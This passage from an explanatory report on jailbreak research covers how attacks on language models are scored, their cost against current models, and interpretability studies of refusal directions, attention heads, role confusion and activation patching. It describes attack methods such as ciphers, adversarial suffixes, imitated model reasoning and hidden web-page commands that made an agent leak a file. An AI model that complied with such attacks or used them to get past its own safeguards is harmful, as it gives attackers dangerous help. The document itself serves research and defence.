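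Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse most of them. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Across the experiments, the team found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

This finding is out of date for the strongest models. In 2025 the tax was about as high for large Llama models as for small ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks put the question in a cipher, and stronger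 models were better at decoding it.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to put before a request, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifiers between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

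These figures describe what a determined attacker could get, because the team tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result. All the questions were multiple choice, and an early test on a longer task with several steps showed an average loss of 40%. Getting a jailbroken model to answer one factual question therefore doesn't show that it could carry out a long project.

### Would a weaker tool have done as well?

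A correct answer to a forbidden question may still give the user nothing new. The usual scores do not measure capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives a user beyond what other available tools already provide. Souly and colleagues chose requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means an attack could earn a perfect StrongREJECT score with no capability gain.

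To measure the gain from a jailbreak, an evaluator can put the same questions to the jailbroken model, to a weaker model that anyone can use, and to a person with a search engine, then have experts grade the answers without knowing their source. The study of Claude models made a rough comparison of this kind. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on average than an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions. At least on questions like these, an attacker would have gained something by jailbreaking the stronger model instead of using the weaker one without a jailbreak.

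Anthropic made a claim of this kind in the Fable 5 dispute when it stated that the outputs gave no meaningful gain. Outsiders could have tested this by giving Pliny's requests to weaker models, but only if they had the complete requests and answers.

### One try or a hundred

An attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. If each try has an independent chance p of success, then:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

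With p = 2% and 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker can expect about two successes and 98 failures. An attacker who posts one of the successes has shown that the model can produce the answer, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the technique usually works.

The formula applies only if every request has the same 2% chance. If the attack always works on two requests out of 100 and never on the others, the average chance per try is still 2%, but 100 tries on each request would succeed on only 2% of the requests, not 87%. The average can't distinguish these cases, so a good report gives the number of successes for each request.

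Researchers have made false comparisons between jailbreaks by giving them different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study's method got 392 tries per request (eight sampled answers under each of 49 settings), while GCG got one. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once on 98% of requests.

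Repeating the plain request is a surprisingly strong attack by this measure. Chouldechova's team sent each of the 160 doubtful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting, and counted at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Most of the others scored below 60%.

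Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed tries will produce at least one false success on more than 99% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues saw a sign of this when they sent plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each. Keyword search marked all 50 requests as successful, and the scoring model marked half. Some of the answers that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

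Counting the best of many tries is reasonable because a real attacker can usually try again. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts has a weakness. But a paper has to report the number of tries beside the success rate, and any comparison has to give both sides the same number of tries.

Small samples cause a different problem. Suppose a claimant reports ten successes in ten trials. The true success rate could still be well below 100%, because a less reliable technique sometimes has a lucky run. To find the lowest plausible rate, statisticians ask which value of p would produce ten straight successes only 5% of the time:

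p^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.74

If a jailbreak succeeds in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 74%. This calculation holds only if the trials were independent, the claimant fixed the number of trials in advance, and the requests were a fair sample of those the technique is supposed to work on. If the ten successes came from 20 attempts, the bound drops to about 30%. If all ten trials used the same request, they provide little evidence about any other request.

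### A comparison under the same conditions

Success rates from separate studies are rarely comparable, since the studies usually differ in several of these choices at once. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, which rules out comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-100 rate. The measurements must also be accurate enough to support the conclusion, which rules out rates from a judge that misjudges one model's responses more often than another's.

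FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is a good current example of a more controlled measurement, because all four models faced the same attacks. The group broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, and its software recombined these parts into a large number of attacks. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak excludes lucky single answers. (Ten successes in ten trials, with a lower bound of 74%, would not quite establish a rate that high. Eleven in eleven would.)

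The cost estimates below come from FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. They assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

| Model | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | More than $14,000 |
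| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | More than $14,000 |

The cost of a jailbreak is often more informative than a success rate because it includes failed attempts, but it depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and it found that for some models, real expertise led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left some known attacks out of the test.

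Kaur shows that a failed attack is informative only if it would have been more likely to succeed against a less safe model. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it broke both kinds equally often, a failure would be no evidence either way. FAR.AI's tools found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weaker models, so their failure against the other two probably reflects a real difference in protection.

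FAR.AI's automated search does not show that no universal jailbreak exists. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks. Skilled testers may find jailbreaks that an automated search misses, and OpenAI's fixes may have made FAR.AI's later search harder.

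FAR.AI's and Franco's results for Fable 5 don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measured different things. FAR.AI looked for one technique that worked across most requests about weapons or cyberattacks. Franco counted individual harmful answers to requests in ten broad categories, including insults and misinformation, and the judges confirmed 620 from Fable 5. In Franco's cybersecurity category, the two attacks used on all three models succeeded against Fable 5 on only 0.28% of attempts.

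## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak works?

Researchers can study what a jailbreak changes inside an open-weight model by recording the model's activations with and without the jailbreak text, then altering the activations directly to see whether this produces the same behavior. Studies since 2024 have linked several internal quantities to refusal, but their findings differ on whether all jailbreaks affect the same ones.

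### The refusal direction

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the end of each one. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

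r = mean(activations on harmful instructions) − mean(activations on harmless instructions)

This gives a different r for every layer and token position, so the team tested the candidates and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

The team then erased the direction by removing the part of the activations that pointed along r. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding r made models begin to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models.

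Removing the direction worked less well on some models. After the team removed it from the smallest Llama 2 model, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without its developer's default instructions, but only 22.6% with them. Something other than this direction was apparently still producing refusals.

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing the direction. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction itself might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might not match any concept people have a word for.

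### How a string of nonsense weakened it

Erasing a direction is a direct intervention. To see whether text could have a similar effect, Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix, a string of the kind that GCG finds, and studied it in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a very small model. They ran 128 harmful instructions three times each: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time they calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations h at the last token:

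cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

Dividing the dot product of the two vectors by both their lengths gives a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on how closely their directions agree. This similarity was high for harmful instructions, both alone and with the random string added. Adding the adversarial suffix instead reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions.

The team traced part of this effect to attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the suffix was present, they drew mostly on the suffix instead, so less information about the harmful instruction reached the point where the answer begins.

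The random string shows that adding text alone did not cause the drop. But the result covers one suffix and one model, and later studies found that similar attacks do not always weaken refusal signals in other models.

### Do different jailbreaks have the same effect?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether jailbreaks that look nothing alike do similar things inside a model. They used 352 harmful requests, seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests for a poem and GCG's nonsense strings. For each type that worked well enough, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

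jailbreak vector = mean(activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

They then subtracted the vector from a model's activations while it processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%. On the four models easiest to jailbreak, subtracting a vector cut the average rate to between 0% and 14%, even though most of the attacks were of a different type from those used to produce the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate at 57% to 71%. A disturbance of that size therefore stops a good share of jailbreaks by itself, but subtracting the jailbreak vectors stopped far more.

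The vector built from GCG's strings cut the rate to 0% on all three models where the team tried it. This weakens the argument that nonsense strings work through a separate mechanism, since they and readable prompts cause overlapping changes inside the model.

Ball and colleagues think the overlap is largely a reduced perception of harm. They built a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered activations along this direction at the end of the request. They then removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the experiment. On Vicuna 13B, 48% of attacks still worked after the subtraction, up from 2% before the component was removed. On MPT 7B, the exception among the seven models, removing the component made almost no difference.

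However, the size of the drop in the harmfulness signal did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Asking for a poem lowered the signal more than most other jailbreaks did, but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. One role-play prompt lowered it much less on Qwen 14B but succeeded on 96% of requests.

The transfer between types is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Most jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the activations toward it. Ball and colleagues had shown that such a push makes models refuse even harmless questions, so it could stop a jailbreak regardless of how the jailbreak worked. The vectors without the harmfulness component avoid most of this problem, and they still beat a random vector on every model, though on Vicuna 13B only by 48% to 66%.

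Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two when tested on types of attack included in their training data.

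The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. For each of the most successful attacks, the team trained a probe without that attack and then tested the probe on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It stayed above 70% only on Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training. The probes did worse than guessing on many of the left-out attacks, which suggests that a pattern linked to success in one attack can be linked to failure in another.

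Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Without steering, the models complied with 21% of 100 plain harmful requests on average. Steering with a linear probe, which reads only one direction, could raise this to 28% or lower it to 15%. Steering with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of activations, could raise it to 41% or lower it to 5%. The features the network found therefore affect behavior, and a single direction seems to capture only part of them. The team does not rule out a universal feature that its probes were too simple to detect.

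The two results can both be right because Ball and colleagues compared the same request with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with ones that failed. If nearly every jailbreak lowers the harmfulness signal, including those that fail, the drop will appear in the first comparison but won't help predict which jailbreaks work. The weak link between the size of the drop and the success rate fits this explanation. Jailbreaks probably share part of their internal effect, but their success also depends on features specific to the attack and the model.

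### Harm not recognized, or recognized and not refused

A model might answer a harmful request because its activations don't represent the harm, or because they do but don't trigger a refusal. In the second case, a probe could detect the harm even though the model answers the request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and again a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that chat software adds. For plain harmful instructions that a model had wrongly answered, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions, but the activations at the end of the added text resembled those for harmless instructions that the model had answered. Harmless instructions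 that the model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

Each position gives a direction, and pushing along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, the team added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

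A reader of the team's LessWrong post about the paper objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The team replied that the refusal direction seems to promote the words models use when refusing, and left open whether models represent the act of declining at all. This is a problem for half of the test, because if the refusal direction only makes words like "No" more likely, the model would keep replying "No" even if its assessment of the request had changed. The other half is more convincing, since a direction that makes the model reply "Certainly" can't just be promoting words of refusal.

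When Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was weak throughout, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal. On prompts that had made the model Qwen2 comply, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model that reads only text. Qwen2 therefore contained the information needed to catch most of these prompts.

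*HARC* (2026) measures both signals for three well-known attacks while the model reads the prompt. Two of these are DAN, an old role-play prompt, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Stays | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Falls below zero | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR is the most surprising case because it succeeds while the refusal signal is active, so a jailbreak does not require a weak refusal signal. Once the model started answering, both signals became strong again under DAN and PAIR, but too late to change the course of the answer.

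Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it could make a model refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that a refusal direction does that too. So some of what Ball and colleagues describe as a lower perception of harm could be a weaker tendency to refuse.

### Individual attention heads

A direction summarizes the work of many components. Two studies tried to find which attention heads matter most.

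*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. For Llama-2-7B, it calculated how much each attention head raised the score of the token "Sorry" compared with "Sure". One head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the agreement head) contributed most to agreeing to safe ones. The table shows both heads' output during jailbreaks, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal output on harmful requests or the agreement head's normal output on safe ones.

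| Prompt given to Llama-2-7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The measurements reported by He and colleagues do not support their conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Under GCG and PAIR, the refusal head was as active as under a plain harmful request, and only the agreement head changed much. GPTFuzz mainly weakened the refusal head. DeepInception made the model's heads behave almost as they do for a safe request.

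The same attack can also have different internal effects in different models. DeepInception cut the refusal head's output to 0.10 in Llama-2-7B but only to 0.70 in Llama-2-13B. GCG did not affect the refusal head in Llama-2-7B, whereas Arditi and colleagues' suffix strongly reduced the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. A claim that a technique "turns off refusal inside the model" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model.

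Some jailbroken answers, including several that Franco read, open with a refusal and then comply. He and his colleagues followed one such answer token by token. The refusal head was strongly active during the opening words, then became less active, and the model began to provide what the prompt asked for. A measurement at the first token alone would have suggested that the model had successfully refused.

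The team found these heads by calculating how much they contributed to particular words, which does not show what would happen without them. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by switching heads off in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They studied an attack that controls how the model's answer begins, which requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Using activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), they found a few influential heads in Llama-2-7B. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if doing so made the attack succeed less often.

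| Heads switched off | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 24% | 58% |
| Three safety heads | 34% | 38% | 75% |
| Three continuation heads | 11% | 20% | 44% |
| Three random heads | 16% | 23% | 58% |

The columns are three sets of harmful requests. Changing random heads made almost no difference, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. Strengthening continuation heads had a larger effect than switching them off. When the team multiplied the output of a single continuation head by five, the jailbreak success rate on AdvBench rose from 16% to 54%. The percentages are rough because the team judged success by matching fixed patterns in the first 32 tokens of each answer.

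Deng and colleagues interpret the attack as a conflict between two tendencies. A model first learns to continue any text plausibly, and safety training later teaches it to stop and refuse. An answer that already begins cooperatively makes the model more likely to continue.

The safety heads seem to serve different functions in different models. The team strengthened or removed these heads and asked each model whether requests were harmful. Without them, Llama-2-7B labeled 52% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 89%, so its safety heads appear to help recognize harm. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 97% correctly with or without its safety heads. When the team strengthened them fivefold, the figure fell to 45% because the model began to reply "No" to the question, so its safety heads appear to carry out the refusal itself. An attack on the safety heads might therefore defeat recognition of harm in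 one model and refusal in another of the same size.

The two studies also highlight different heads in Llama-2-7B. He and colleagues single out heads in layers 21 and 26, while Deng and colleagues' main examples are in layers 13 and 27. The studies used different methods and attacks. Their results are a reason for caution about finding the one component that a jailbreak disables, because which component is identified seems to depend on how researchers look for it.

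### When text sounds like the model's own reasoning

Chat software uses tags to mark the role of each piece of text, such as the user's message, a web page that a tool has fetched, or the model's private reasoning. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. For instance, a model should act on the conclusions of its own reasoning but not obey a command it finds on a web page.

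Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify a role mostly by how the text sounds, not by its tag. They tested this with an attack that puts an imitation of the model's private reasoning in the user's message. The six models tested, all from OpenAI, complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests when these were sent plainly or with standard jailbreaks. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the other three, all versions of GPT-5.

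The style of the imitated argument affected success far more than its quality. Plausible reasons for complying worked 63% of the time, and absurd ones 60%. When another language model rewrote the text to keep its meaning but remove the target's characteristic phrasing, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

To look for the cause, the team built probes that estimate which role a model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, placing the same passages inside each kind of tag so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tried one on a conversation about gardening. For tokens in the model's reasoning, the probe's estimated probability of the reasoning role averaged 85%. This average fell only to 83% when the team removed all the tags, and it was still 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's message.

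The imitated reasoning scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten version. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest-scoring group. Some of this rise was expected, because the 626 attempts include both the original and the rewritten texts, and the team already knew that the rewritten ones scored lower and failed more often.

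A separate experiment gives broader support. The team made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to leak a file by hiding a command in web pages, varying only the words around the command. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probe's score for "this is the user speaking" increased. The score also predicted success among attempts that used the same kind of framing.

The team changed the text and measured the activations, but did not change the role signal directly, so the activations may only correlate with the real cause. Still, this is among the best examples of a prompt that works through something narrower than persuasion. The prompt is fluent, and it works nearly as well with an absurd argument as with a sensible one, but it mostly fails when paraphrased. The argument did not convince the model, though someone reading the prompt might reasonably assume it had. The team published its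 method, so other researchers can test this explanation.

### Is refusal one direction or many?

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in many models. A model may still have other ways to refuse, and later work suggests that it has several.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes a direct challenge by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cone-shaped regions of activation space that contain infinitely many directions, each able to control refusal. On this view, the difference between two averages is one of many usable directions.

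*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more alike. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, but erasing directions still left other refusal components.

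The team explained this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Each feature often corresponds to something more specific than a single direction found by averaging. The different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each kind also had its own features, which mainly affected the refusal's style. Pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions would activate the shared core, which explains why the directions have similar effects even though they differ.

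The harmfulness signal seems to be less unified. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study posted on LessWrong, likewise found that types of harm do not share one direction. It adds that probes can score well on familiar data by detecting superficial features such as particular words. This may partly explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes failed on new attacks.

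The single direction is best understood as an effective means of controlling refusal in many models, rather than the place where refusal is stored. This explains why erasing it had such a large effect, and why Llama 2 still refused most requests even after the erasure when given its default instructions.

Researchers also calculate the "refusal direction" in different ways. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts that it refused. It measures similarity at the last token of the prompt in one model and at the fifth from last in another. The signals change so much within a few tokens that a reported drop in "the refusal direction" means little unless the report also gives the definition, the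 layer and the token.

### Most of the evidence comes from small models

These studies needed models whose activations outsiders could record, and most of the models were small.

| Study | Open-weight models examined internally | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 | 1.8 to 72 billion |
| Ball and colleagues | 7 | 3 to 14 billion |
| Kirch and colleagues | 5 | 3 to 8 billion |
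| He and colleagues | 5 | 7 to 13 billion |
| Deng and colleagues | 2 | 7 billion |
| Ye and colleagues | 4 | 20 to 120 billion |

Many of the models tested were also old when the studies appeared. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and even simple jailbreaks work on Vicuna. Newer models have had different safety training, and many of them reason at length before answering, which gives them more chances to refuse. Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not apply to larger or proprietary models.

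The work by Ye and colleagues comes closest to covering current systems, but they measured activations only in open-weight models. Their attack also worked on GPT-5, which is consistent with the same cause but does not establish it. Anthropic's probes show that a developer can detect harmful exchanges from the activations of a large closed model, but not what a jailbreak changes inside the model. If two 7-billion-parameter models use their safety heads differently, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 may not work like either of them.

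### Known jailbreaks already change the model's internals

Prompts change a model's activations when the model processes them, though some researchers treat an internal effect as a sign that a jailbreak is more than a prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts lower the similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction, which agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found for their suffix. The paper concludes that jailbreaks are "not merely prompt tricks", but this is a false contrast because the jailbreaks it studied were prompts.

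Nearly every technique in this section, including role-play, fiction, requests for poems and strings of nonsense, is also ordinary text, and researchers have measured the effects of these techniques on refusal directions, harmfulness directions or particular attention heads. Many of the techniques are several years old and public. If Amer released recordings showing that an undisclosed conversational technique weakens the refusal direction, the technique would share that effect with DAN. To be a new kind of attack, it would have to change something that equally successful known jailbreaks do not change, and that change would have to cause the model to comply.

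## What evidence would show that a jailbreak uses a specific internal mechanism?

A jailbreak can succeed and change a model's activations without succeeding because of that change. A researcher can gather evidence about the mechanism in six ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: counting how often the technique succeeds, comparing it with matched text, removing parts of the prompt, reading the activations with probes, changing the activations directly, and predicting results on requests and models not yet tested.

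### What tests on the text alone can show

The pattern of a jailbreak's successes can make some explanations less likely, although a high success rate alone does not show why a model complied. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) studied prompts framed in regional dialects. Among the prompts that worked, length had almost no correlation with the number of queries the attack needed, so the attack probably does not work by burying the request in long text. The paper proposes that the framing gets around the rules of thumb a model uses to spot danger, which could be true whichever components of the model are involved.

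A useful test compares the jailbreak with a control prompt that has the same meaning, length and style but lacks the feature that supposedly matters. If the control works just as often, the feature is unnecessary. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) used a test like this on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. Replacing one word with a synonym without harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, which could be chance, so editing a request is not enough to make a model answer. Particular words affect refusal even when the meaning stays the same, but the comparison does not show what they do inside the model.

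Researchers can also move a phrase without changing its words, as Deng and colleagues did with the cooperative opening phrase from their attack. Llama-2-7B never complied when the phrase was inside the user's message but often did when it began the model's own answer, so the meaning of the words cannot explain the difference.

Closely matched prompts are hard to find among existing ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful requests that contained alarming words with harmful requests that did not. A Qwen model refused all of them, while a second model refused 66% of those with alarming words and 59% of those without. Alarming words seemed to matter more in harmless requests, but all the harmless requests with such words came from one public collection and all those without came from another, so other differences between the collections could have contributed. The paper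 therefore treats its estimate of the words' effect as an upper bound.

Removing parts of a prompt shows which parts its effect depends on, but it usually changes the meaning too. *Which Words a Model Fears* deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from 57 requests, and refusals fell by 4 to 50 points. A request without that phrase is more innocent, so the model may have been right to answer it. Removal can also miss a cause. If a jailbreak contains two passages that would each work alone, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant until the researcher deletes them together.

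### A signal in the activations may be a byproduct

A probe that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed shows that the activations contain relevant information, but the model may not use that information. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that skip some layers to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had correctly detected danger. The researchers then changed whether a single later layer ran. Skipping a layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a safe refusal in one. Seven cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that later layers can change the outcome after a probe can already detect the danger.

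Besides reading activations, Kadali and Papalexakis also bypassed the layers where jailbreak prompts stood out most, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety mechanisms. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts, and the model still handled 94% of harmless prompts normally. The bypassed layers evidently affect the answers, but bypassing a whole layer removes much more than the pattern the researchers had found there.

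A probe may also be responding to vocabulary. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models reason about cause and effect, tested for this by changing words such as "cause" and "influence" while keeping the facts the same. Its probe was not responding only to those words. Researchers could test a jailbreak probe the same way by rewriting harmful requests without their typical vocabulary.

The clearest cautionary example is a study of a harmless word puzzle. Park and colleagues gave language models a long list of words produced by wandering around a four-by-four grid with one word in each square. As the list grew, the models got better at predicting a valid next word, and their activations for the 16 words came to form a grid. The researchers concluded that the models used this internal map to make their predictions.

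*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found a simpler explanation. Certain attention heads look up what followed the same word earlier in the list. Switching off 32 of these heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 40%, but the grid remained. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. The same grid also appeared without a model when the researchers gave each word a random list of numbers and mixed in its neighbors' numbers once. According to the post, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that such representations are largely "inert", meaning that models form them but struggle to use them. Whether the grid has any role is still disputed.

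A jailbreak's internal signature could be a byproduct in the same way. To find out, a researcher has to change the signature and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Activation patching, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some of a model's activations with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. For a jailbreak, the test goes as follows:

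1. The researcher gives the model a plain harmful request, which it refuses, and saves the activations.
2. The researcher gives it the same request with the jailbreak. The model complies, and the researcher saves these activations too.
3. The researcher runs the jailbreak again but replaces the value of one component, such as one attention head, with its value from the plain run. The model computes everything after that point from the mixture.
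4. The model writes a full answer, and a judge decides whether it is a refusal.
5. The researcher repeats this for many requests, then does the reverse by putting the jailbreak's value into the plain run.
6. The researcher makes control changes of the same size, such as random ones.

The result is easiest to read as a share of the jailbreak's total effect:

share restored = (refusal rate after the patch − refusal rate under the jailbreak) / (refusal rate on plain requests − refusal rate under the jailbreak)

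For the reverse patch, the top line becomes the refusal rate on plain requests minus the rate after the patch.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | Refusal rate | Share of the 85-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 95% | |
| Jailbreak | 10% | |
| Jailbreak, one component restored from the plain run | 78% | 68 / 85 = 80% |
| Jailbreak, random change of equal size | 14% | 4 / 85 = 5% |
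| Plain request, same component set to its jailbreak value | 40% | 55 / 85 = 65% |

Suppose a researcher undoes a jailbreak's change to one component, leaves its other effects in place, and finds that 80% of refusals return. This supports the claim that the jailbreak depends on changing that component. Something else probably accounts for the remaining 20%.

The 5% figure makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have stopped the jailbreak. But a single random change might be unusually weak, so a researcher should try many and report the whole range of results.

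In runs with no jailbreak text, changing the component alone produces 65% of the jailbreak's effect, so the change is partly sufficient. The 80% and the 65% measure different things and can't be added together, because undoing one of several causes that work together can remove an effect that none of them could produce alone.

Sample size also matters. If the researcher used 100 requests, chance could move the 78% by about 8 points in either direction, so the restored share could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 90%.

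A high share is weak evidence if the patch is very large. Copying the whole last layer from the plain run would restore the refusal almost by definition, because that layer determines the model's next word. The researcher should also apply the patch to harmless requests. If the model starts refusing those too, the patch makes refusal more likely in general and reveals little about the jailbreak.

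These numbers don't show that the mechanism is new, either. If restoring the same component also recovered 75% of the effect of an equally successful role-play prompt, the jailbreak would work largely the same way as role-play.

### A handful of changes that restored refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) used patching to explain individual jailbreaks. They asked how few internal changes would make a successful jailbreak fail.

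The LOCA method starts with a request that a model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It then changes the jailbreak run one step at a time, with each change affecting one sparse autoencoder feature at one token. At each step, LOCA estimates which change would bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal and copies in that feature's value from the run on the original request. It then recalculates and repeats, up to 20 times.

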